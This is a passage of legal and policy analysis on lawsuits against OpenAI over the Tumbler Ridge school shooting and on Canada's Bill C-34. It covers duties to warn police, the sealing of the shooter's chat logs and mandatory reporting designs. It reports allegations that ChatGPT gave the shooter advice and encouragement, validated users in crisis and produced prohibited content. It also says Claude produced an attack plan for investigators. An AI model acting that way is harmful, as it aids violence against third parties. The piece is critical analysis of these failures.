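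A killer's deliberate decision often breaks the legal link between someone else's carelessness and the deaths, but usually not when the defendant had a duty to guard against exactly that kind of killing. So on the claim that OpenAI failed to call the police, this defence adds little to the dispute over whether it had a duty to do so.

OpenAI can also try to argue that others share the blame. Under a measure that California voters passed in 1986, a negligent defendant pays only its own percentage share of non-economic damages, such as the loss of a child's companionship. Jurors could assign shares to the shooter, to Bryant if the FBI's allegations are true, and perhaps to the police force that returned guns to the home. OpenAI's September list of British Columbian institutions resembles an early version of this argument. That argument would be especially awkward for the province, which is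 suing OpenAI but is also responsible for much of the local health and school system.

### Aiding and abetting, and defective design

The claims about ChatGPT's replies are different because they concern what OpenAI's product did rather than what its staff failed to do. A company that helps create a danger can owe a duty to the people it endangers even without a special relationship.

To win on aiding and abetting, the plaintiffs generally have to show that OpenAI knew about the planned wrong and gave substantial help or encouragement. It may be hard to prove both about the same conversations. OpenAI's employees read messages in the first account, but the company says it didn't know about the second account until after the shooting. If ChatGPT gave its worst advice in the second account, the employees hadn't seen the conversations that helped the shooter most. The plaintiffs could argue that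 OpenAI knew about any message ChatGPT processed, but accepting that would be a large step because it would mean that OpenAI knows everything its users type.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim, holding that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove the group responsible from their platforms. OpenAI can compare its failure to alert police with Twitter's inaction. The comparison is much weaker for ChatGPT's replies, because ChatGPT reportedly wrote advice and encouragement itself, whereas Twitter hosted other people's posts.

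A less redacted version of OpenAI's November motion became public on 7 December. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of selectively quoting and characterising the chats. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

Those numbers help OpenAI on aiding and abetting, since a company that wanted to assist a killer would not have built a chatbot that refused her so often. But they don't show how often ChatGPT answered, and a plaintiff needs only a few answers that mattered. With 1,800 refusals, ChatGPT would have answered 200 times if she made 2,000 dangerous requests and 3,200 times if she made 5,000.

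If most of the refusals were in the second account, OpenAI's software refused her requests several times a day on average between the ban and the attack, yet the company says it still didn't know who she was. It would then be arguing that its software recognised and refused hundreds of dangerous requests, but that nobody at the company noticed the user making them.

The two sides also disagree about an update to ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The plaintiffs say it made violent material easier for her to get. OpenAI says that after several safety-focused replies in a row, she complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If this is right, it weakens the link between ChatGPT and the final planning, which she allegedly did with Bryant from November. Some link would remain, because she reportedly asked ChatGPT about school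 shootings on the day of the attack. IT之家 noted that OpenAI's defence is not a denial that the chatbot produced the disputed content.

British Columbia's lawyers also attack ChatGPT's design, writing that its protections were "inadequate and unenforced" and that it kept mirroring and validating users in crisis and producing prohibited content. California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

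The second test could help the plaintiffs, because it puts part of the burden of proof on OpenAI and other companies' chatbots can serve as a comparison. In tests by CCDH and CNN in late 2025, Claude discouraged simulated teenage attackers far more often than its competitors did. That suggests a safer design was possible at about the time Van Rootselaar was using her second account. OpenAI could reply that stricter refusals would also have blocked novelists, historians and worried parents, and that Claude, too, produced an attack plan for the GAO's investigators.

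Whether the tests apply at all is less certain, because judges wrote them for physical products. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a defective product after readers ate poisonous mushrooms it had described. ChatGPT's answers are words, like the guide's, but engineers chose its memory, its age checks and its tendency to agree with people. The plaintiffs will do better to challenge those features than particular sentences.

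### Free speech and Section 230

OpenAI's other main defence in November was that the First Amendment should give conversations with chatbots the same free-speech protection as books and video games. American courts have mostly rejected suits that blame a song, film or game for somebody's violence. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quoted the usual reason, that people should be able to create works without a jury holding them liable for what "a tiny fraction of the audience" does.

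But ChatGPT answers one person after reading what that person has typed, whereas a novelist writes for everyone and doesn't know that a particular reader has just described wanting to kill people. Even in older cases, courts have allowed claims over speech that gave practical help or created an obvious danger. In 1997 a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest led teenagers to race across Los Angeles, killing another driver.

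There is little law on chatbots themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit and said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. Her view doesn't bind the California court. FIRE, an American free-speech group, criticised her analysis as cursory on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that even if the output is speech, it isn't automatically protected.

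The First Amendment also has little to do with OpenAI's failure to refer the user to police. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's staff should have contacted police without trying to hold the company liable for anything ChatGPT wrote. The negligence claims could therefore proceed even if OpenAI won completely on free speech.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act seems to be a smaller part of the defence. It prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people usually can't sue a forum over a user's post. The law fits chatbots poorly because, as Semafor pointed out, the company's own servers produce the messages. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework."

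OpenAI could try to use Section 230 for the messages Van Rootselaar wrote, but the plaintiffs aren't suing over the publication of those messages. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find rape victims, because a warning would not have required the site to remove or edit anyone's posts. A claim that OpenAI should have warned the police is similar.

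### The Florida cases

The nearest parallel is in Florida, where a woman has sued OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has replied that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning. He relies on the state's consumer-protection law and on common law, and accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers, so the state may not need to prove a duty to call the police. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its models had repeatedly encouraged both men to seek real-world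 support and that it had cooperated with police. The attorney general is also running a separate criminal investigation over the university shooting, in which prosecutors would have to meet a much higher standard of proof. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have stronger facts on the failure to warn, because OpenAI's staff had read Van Rootselaar's messages eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, whereas OpenAI says it found the university suspect's account only after the Florida State shooting.

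### How the chat records became public

British Columbia asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat history before suing the company, but OpenAI refused. "We should all be asking them why," Sharma said when she announced the suit. The refusal may have backfired, since the province can now demand, as a plaintiff, evidence that it could previously only request.

The province's privacy commissioner, an independent official, has been trying to get some of the same material since February. In October, OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the commissioner's order to produce it. The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether that use was appropriate, "including the potential for responses to influence behaviour", according to The Canadian Press. The investigation is not about the missed referral itself. OpenAI's challenge is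 in tension with its argument in September that lawyers could compel evidence more easily in British Columbia, though it was presumably thinking of evidence from police and hospitals rather than its own files.

In California, the dispute was over OpenAI's request to seal the parts of the plaintiffs' filings that quoted the chats. American courts presume that the public may see court filings, and anyone who wants to seal evidence central to a case usually has to give specific and compelling reasons. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December that OpenAI and Altman had not done so. She called their blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the exchanges, The Canadian Press reported.

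Corley rejected all three of OpenAI's reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited the RCMP's investigation, but the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything. It cited privacy law in British Columbia, but the province opposed sealing, and nobody there had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more the request had been pending. It also argued that the Stored Communications Act prohibited disclosure, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

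OpenAI had to prove its case for secrecy and failed. The judge left open the possibility that the Act could apply to a chatbot, so a company with better arguments might succeed in a later case. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, added that OpenAI also failed to show that the Act covered the second account.

There are reasonable arguments on both sides of the wider question. If a user's message to ChatGPT counts as a message to OpenAI, the company is its recipient, and the Act lets a recipient agree to disclosure. The part of the Act on storing and processing data also requires that the provider not be authorised to read the contents for other purposes, so it may not cover providers that scan or use messages for their own business. The California Supreme Court took up that issue in a case about Snap, the company behind Snapchat. In *Snap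 Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, urged the court to keep such companies within the Act when they read messages for legitimate business purposes.

Stanford CIS (2026), a centre for internet law at Stanford University, argued that the Act covers both users' prompts and chatbots' responses, so American police must get a warrant for either. OpenAI's opponents need the opposite to be true. Without the Act's warrant rule, users' privacy would depend on the Constitution and OpenAI's own policy. If OpenAI loses this argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases, it can't easily blame the Act for its silence in June 2025, although it hasn't publicly tried to.

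Corley allowed narrow redactions, mostly those the plaintiffs had requested. They cover "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives and other weapons, and some details about living people. She refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems are a central issue in the cases.

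She ordered the documents released on 8 December, except for the weapons material. According to Faisal, the plaintiffs also planned to file amended complaints that day, quoting the chats at length. The parties had until 17 December to say what they wanted to keep sealed in the complete logs. Quotations chosen by the plaintiffs' lawyers will include the worst exchanges. OpenAI had asked the court to publish less of the logs, but its objection to selective quotation is a good reason to publish more of them, including the 1,800 refusals.

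## February to December 2026: whether the law should require reporting

In early December 2026, neither Canadian law nor American federal law required an AI company to tell the police about a user who seemed to be planning violence. Canada's main proposal, Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require chatbot companies to disclose how they decide whether to call the police, but would not require them to call.

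The federal government introduced the bill on 10 June. By 5 December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which amendments succeed. Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, said he was open to changes. MediaPolicy.ca expected the two main disputes to be over a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of online hate, neither of which has much to do with reports to the police.

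### What British Columbia asked for

Osman reported that in late February Solomon and Miller were drafting laws on privacy and online harms but had not decided whether to cover chatbots. Heidi Tworek of the University of British Columbia, a member of the government's expert panel on online safety, said generative AI was accelerating problems already seen on social media, making it more urgent to give platforms a duty to act responsibly. Bill C-34 contains a "duty to act responsibly" that applies to large chatbot services.

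In April Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said the province would look to follow Manitoba with its own rules if Ottawa did not protect children from social media and chatbots (CFJC Today's *Feds need to bring in social media and AI protections for kids* (2026)). The day after the federal government introduced its bill, she welcomed it but said it lacked a requirement the province had requested, that AI companies report violent content to police (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

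Follman's September report on the shooter's chats led to new demands. Sharma said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Four days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law.

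A province could probably create a reporting duty without the federal government, since several provinces already require hospitals to tell the police about gunshot wounds. But a company with users across Canada might then face different reporting thresholds in different provinces, which is one reason Eby had asked for a national standard.

### A guideline instead of a duty

Section 17 of the bill's first-reading text deals most directly with what happened in June 2025. It would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content on its service, what information to send and how to send it. The guidelines would apply to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

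That is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. In Canadian law, reasonable suspicion means a reasonable possibility based on facts, whereas reasonable belief is closer to a probability. The bill requires only a suspicion that a risk exists. The risk need not be imminent, and the user need not have named a target. The employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar would have had little trouble meeting this test.

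The Commission could still recommend reports in only some of these cases. It would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression, and it might decide that a company should call the police only when several warning signs appear together. A guideline that only repeated the statutory phrase could lead to a great many reports about harmless users, for the reasons given in the section on false alarms.

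A company could ignore the guidelines without breaking the law, because "should" does not create a duty. The bill would allow penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and more for the most serious offences. But these would apply to breaches of the company's duties under the Act, such as the duty to submit a safety plan, and not to a failure to make a referral. The guidelines could still have some indirect legal effect if judges used them to decide what a careful company would have done.

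The guidelines could also recommend reports that privacy law does not clearly allow. PIPEDA's rule on volunteering information about a coming crime requires reasonable grounds to *believe*, not just to suspect. Its exception for disclosures "required by law" would not apply to a company that was only following a recommendation, and its emergency exceptions may not cover a vague danger months away. If Parliament wants companies to report on reasonable suspicion, it should also explicitly allow them to.

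The government might be able to create a reporting duty later without a new Act. Section 52 would require chatbot companies to carry out any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and those measures could include telling the police. A company could object that Parliament chose guidelines for police reports in section 17, so it did not mean to allow a binding rule elsewhere. The wording allows either reading, and a one-sentence amendment could settle the question.

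Michael Geist has criticised the bill for leaving so much undecided. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) writes that government MPs defended leaving dozens of important issues to regulations, and that one of them claimed a bill dealing with everything would be 1,500 pages long. Geist found this implausible and raised the issue again when he testified on 1 December (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). Whether a company must report at all is a basic choice that Parliament could make now. It would be reasonable to let a specialist regulator set the details of the reporting threshold, which may need to change as evidence comes in.

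### What companies would have to disclose

Chatbot companies would have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it. Section 58 would require the plan to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury. The company would also have to say how many reports it made, name each police force it notified and describe the circumstances.

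DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) contrasts this with a duty to act. The law firm suggests that the public will be better able to decide what companies should have to report once it can see their policies and figures.

This would fill some of the gaps in what OpenAI has published. Under section 58, the company could not give only the total number of referrals, as it did in October. The regulator would also receive the criteria for OpenAI's threshold, which would largely address Solomon's complaint in April about its "black box", at least within government.

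The public would learn less, because the published plan must leave out the circumstances of each report and anything that could prejudice an investigation. A company may also withhold trade secrets and confidential technical or commercial information, and it could argue that this covers its detailed criteria. Section 58 does not specifically require figures on how many reports the police found useful or how many worrying cases reviewers closed without a report.

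Outside researchers would not be able to check those closed cases either. The bill would let the Commission give approved research organisations access only to company data listed in the inventory attached to a safety plan. For a chatbot, that inventory excludes users' conversations with it. A researcher could learn how many conversations the software flagged but could not judge whether reviewers had made the right decisions about them.

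The Act would give employees a new way to raise concerns, by writing to the Commission and asking it to keep their names confidential. Submissions about a chatbot would have to concern its harmful replies or behaviour, or the measures the company has taken to comply with the Act. An OpenAI employee could report that ChatGPT was encouraging violence, but it is less clear whether they could report a dangerous user whom the company had declined to refer to police, since the Act would not require a referral.

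DLA Piper warned that even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, it may take years for all of its provisions to come into force, because so many of them depend on regulations.

### Interrupting the conversation

Section 51 would apply well before any report. If a user expresses an intention to harm themselves or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human at that moment. DLA Piper said this was almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge.

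OpenAI says ChatGPT suggested professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times, so another suggestion might have done little. But a live crisis worker could have asked about guns and contacted the emergency services. The word "intention" is the weak point, because if she presented her violent scenarios as fiction, as Follman's reporting suggests she sometimes did, the chatbot might not have treated them as expressing an intention.

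An opinion article carried by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, objects that companies would have to monitor every conversation to find those covered by section 51. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that people would stop asking about subjects such as extremism, crime and mental health, and warns that police could review their chats.

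The government can point to section 12, under which nothing in the bill requires a company to search its service proactively for harmful content, but this is only a partial answer. The bill defines "harmful content" by categories such as incitement to violence and terrorist material, and a user's statement that he wants to kill his supervisor may not fit any of them. A chatbot also cannot interrupt a conversation about violence unless something detects the conversation.

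But the article's conclusion about the police goes further than Section 51, which directs users to a crisis service and does not require sending their conversations to the police. A chatbot already processes each message to answer it, so it could offer the crisis line without showing the message to any employee. OpenAI already scans conversations for violence, so the bill would add less monitoring for its users than the objection implies. The change would be larger for a company that does not scan.

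OpenMedia, a Canadian digital-rights group, asked the committee to make the Commission more independent and to build protection for users' rights into the safety plans (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Independence would matter a good deal for the guidelines on police reports, because the cabinet would appoint the Commission's members. After an attack, ministers will be under pressure to lower the threshold for reporting, and the people a lower threshold would harm are scattered and mostly unaware of it.

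The Canadian constitution may limit what Parliament can require companies to report. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects Charter rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights involved. It notes that freedom of expression does not cover violence or threats of violence. A duty to report explicit threats is therefore easier to defend than one that also covers fantasies, fiction and questions about past massacres. A compulsory report is also more likely than a voluntary one to count as a search by the state, though courts may accept it if the duty is narrow enough.

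### The model of child sexual abuse material

American law already requires technology companies to report child sexual abuse material. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology*, Van Dort proposes those rules as a model for threats of violence. A company that gains actual knowledge of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. Fines for failing to report can reach $850,000 for a first violation by a company with at least 100 million monthly users, and they rise for repeated violations.

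The statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, leaves most of a report's contents to the company's discretion, although Van Dort writes that each report must include the complete communication and information identifying the user. Any law that copied this statute for threats would need to be stricter about what reports contain, so that the police also get the chatbot's replies, which were missing from the sheriff's file in the Florida case.

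The larger difficulty is that intent is much harder to judge than an illegal image. Possessing the image is a crime, so the image is evidence of the offence. Most violent messages are not crimes, and how much they matter depends on what the writer does later.

Even images can mislead. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco whom Google reported after he photographed his sick toddler for a doctor. The police were able to clear him because he had done something specific and they could investigate why. A man whom a company reports for fantasising about a shooting may never be able to prove that he would not have carried it out.

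Fines would also work differently. If a company risks a large fine for missing a threat and nothing for a mistaken report, it will report almost anything that looks violent. But because the duty applies only when a company has actual knowledge, it also gives companies a reason to read fewer conversations, so that they have less to report. American law does not require companies to search for child abuse material, partly because a search that the government compels may need a warrant. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the national centre as a government body or agent when it opened a user's email. A tipline for threats could face the same challenge if its staff read more than the company had already read.

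Canada has a similar reporting law for child sexual abuse material, and Bill C-34 leaves it in place. Despite its general rule against compulsory searches, the bill would let regulations require technology that blocks uploads of this material, but it has no equivalent provision for violence.

Giansante, writing in a personal capacity for CIPPIC, the technology-law clinic, prefers a comparison with banks and health professionals. Canada already requires banks to report transactions that they suspect of involving money laundering or terrorist financing. But banks send those reports to a financial intelligence agency, which analyses them and passes on to the police only information that meets a legal test. Such a low threshold for reporting is workable in large part because of this screening.

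The comparison with health professionals is weaker than Giansante suggests. She writes that they must report patients who pose a serious threat, but the rules vary, and some only allow reporting. Ontario's health privacy law, for instance, permits a practitioner to disclose information to reduce a significant risk of serious bodily harm but does not itself require disclosure. Doctors there must make sure the police are told about a gunshot wound, but a wound, like an illegal image, can be seen.

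### Other reporting laws

The European Union has gone further than either Canada or the United States. Van Dort cites article 18 of the Digital Services Act, which requires companies to promptly inform the authorities of a suspected crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The rule applies to hosting services in general, although she describes it as one for large platforms. It covers likely future crimes as well as past ones, and the danger does not have to be imminent.

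Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is debatable. OpenAI stores what users type, which resembles hosting, but it does so mainly to generate replies, and nobody else sees the messages. The rule would not have applied to a teenager in British Columbia anyway, but it shows that a legislature can write a duty to report threats. It would be a much better precedent if someone published how many reports it produces and how many are right.

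Van Dort found no US federal law that requires a company to report even a credible and serious threat. The first state laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, but neither requires them to tell the police about a user who threatens someone else.

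### The rules of other AI companies

OpenAI's competitors have also left themselves wide discretion. Before the shooting, Google's published policy let the company give information to a government agency if it reasonably believed this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and the policy listed school shootings as an example. Meta's rules on violence described working with police when there was a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety, but Meta wrote them mainly for posts on its social networks. Anthropic's privacy policy let it disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to protect someone's health or safety.

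All three policies were broad enough to permit a report about an account like Van Rootselaar's. None mentioned imminence, so as written they were more permissive than the threshold OpenAI applied in June 2025. The companies still might not have called the police, since a policy that allows disclosure is little evidence of how often it happens. Google and Anthropic also did not describe steps for human review comparable to those OpenAI described in April 2026. Anthropic does sometimes act, as its referral of a Florida user shows.

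OpenAI now says it will "notify" the police, which is firmer than any of those older policies. Section 58 of Bill C-34 would make the companies easier to compare, since each large chatbot service would have to answer the same questions about its criteria and its reports. The section's words "if any" mean that a company with no criteria could comply by saying it has none.

### Which design would have produced a report in June 2025

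The June 2025 account is a useful test for these proposals because OpenAI's staff had already found it and disagreed about it.

| Design | Would the police have received a report? |
| --- | --- |
| Each company sets its own rule | No, as happened |
| Duty to report credible and imminent threats | Probably not |
| Duty to report a reasonable suspicion of serious violence | Probably |
| Duty to send borderline cases to independent experts | Possibly; the experts would have received the case |
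| Duty to disclose criteria and numbers only | No, unless the company had already changed its rule |

A duty to report only clear threats would have turned OpenAI's existing rule into law. The company's leaders had concluded that there was no credible and imminent planning, and they would have concluded the same under such a law, though fear of a fine might have made them more cautious. Van Dort concedes that mandatory reporting may not resolve hard cases like Tumbler Ridge. It would help when a company sees an obvious threat and does nothing, but OpenAI's rule already covers those cases.

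A duty to report on reasonable suspicion probably would have led to a report, provided the law made clear whose suspicion counts. Several employees seem to have had reasonable suspicion, but their leaders overruled them. If only the leaders' suspicion counted, a company could avoid the duty by letting the least worried person decide. But if any reviewer's suspicion were enough, one anxious employee could send a harmless user's conversations to the police.

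Van Dort's own proposal tries to avoid this by taking the decision away from the company. Companies would send content to a tipline, which could consult a body of experts, who would decide whether to tell the police. But she describes this content as what a company's algorithms have flagged as a serious threat. Read literally, that would include everything the software flags before any human review, most of it from harmless people. The experts would then spend their time repeating work that OpenAI's reviewers already do.

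It would be better to send the experts only the cases that human reviewers cannot agree on. Under a simple rule, they would get any case in which a trained reviewer recommended a referral and a manager rejected it. Van Rootselaar's account appears to have qualified. OpenAI would have sent perhaps a few hundred pages of conversation to people with no stake in its reputation and nothing to lose by disagreeing with its leaders.

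If those people had seen only the chats, they would have known as much as OpenAI did and might have split in the same way over whether to call the RCMP. If they could also have asked the police to check their records, they would have learned about the mental-health calls and the gun seizure, and would very likely have referred the case. That access is also the design's most worrying feature, because it would let a new body combine private conversations with police files on people who have done nothing illegal. The body would need strict limits on what it could keep.

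A company could still get around the rule by discouraging staff from making recommendations or by having only one person review each case. Regular audits of a sample of closed cases would make this harder. They would also provide evidence missing from the debate, such as how often reviewers disagree and how often the cautious ones are right.

Disclosure alone would not have led to a report to police, because a published total would not have identified this user to anyone outside OpenAI. But it might have led OpenAI to change its rule earlier. A regulator that had read OpenAI's criteria in 2024 could have asked why a user had to reveal the timing of an attack before OpenAI would report them, and could have cited Section 17's guidelines as a standard. This is the best argument for Bill C-34 as it stands, but it depends on a company accepting advice that it is free to refuse.

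Some other proposals would not have applied to Van Rootselaar's account. The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George want governments to ban children under 16 from using AI tools, Giansante reports, but Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her. The ban in Bill C-34 covers only social media. The bill's duties also exclude private messaging features on social media, so they would probably not cover the kind of Discord messages in which she and Bryant allegedly prepared the attack.

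In her letter, O'Leary offered a voluntary alternative. Osman quotes her as saying that OpenAI would welcome working with the government to bring the industry together and develop "best practices" for referrals, including for young users. Shared practices could be in place years before binding rules and might help smaller companies learn from OpenAI's experience. But they would not resolve Eby's objection that a company faces no consequences for missing its own threshold. Giansante similarly argues that companies will tend not to act as long as they set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong.

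Her prediction does not fit OpenAI's behaviour since the shooting. The company went from at most a few dozen referrals a year to more than 200 in a quarter, though no law required any of them. Publicity and lawsuits were evidently enough to change its incentives, but the change may not last, and this pressure is much weaker on a company whose failures have not yet become public.
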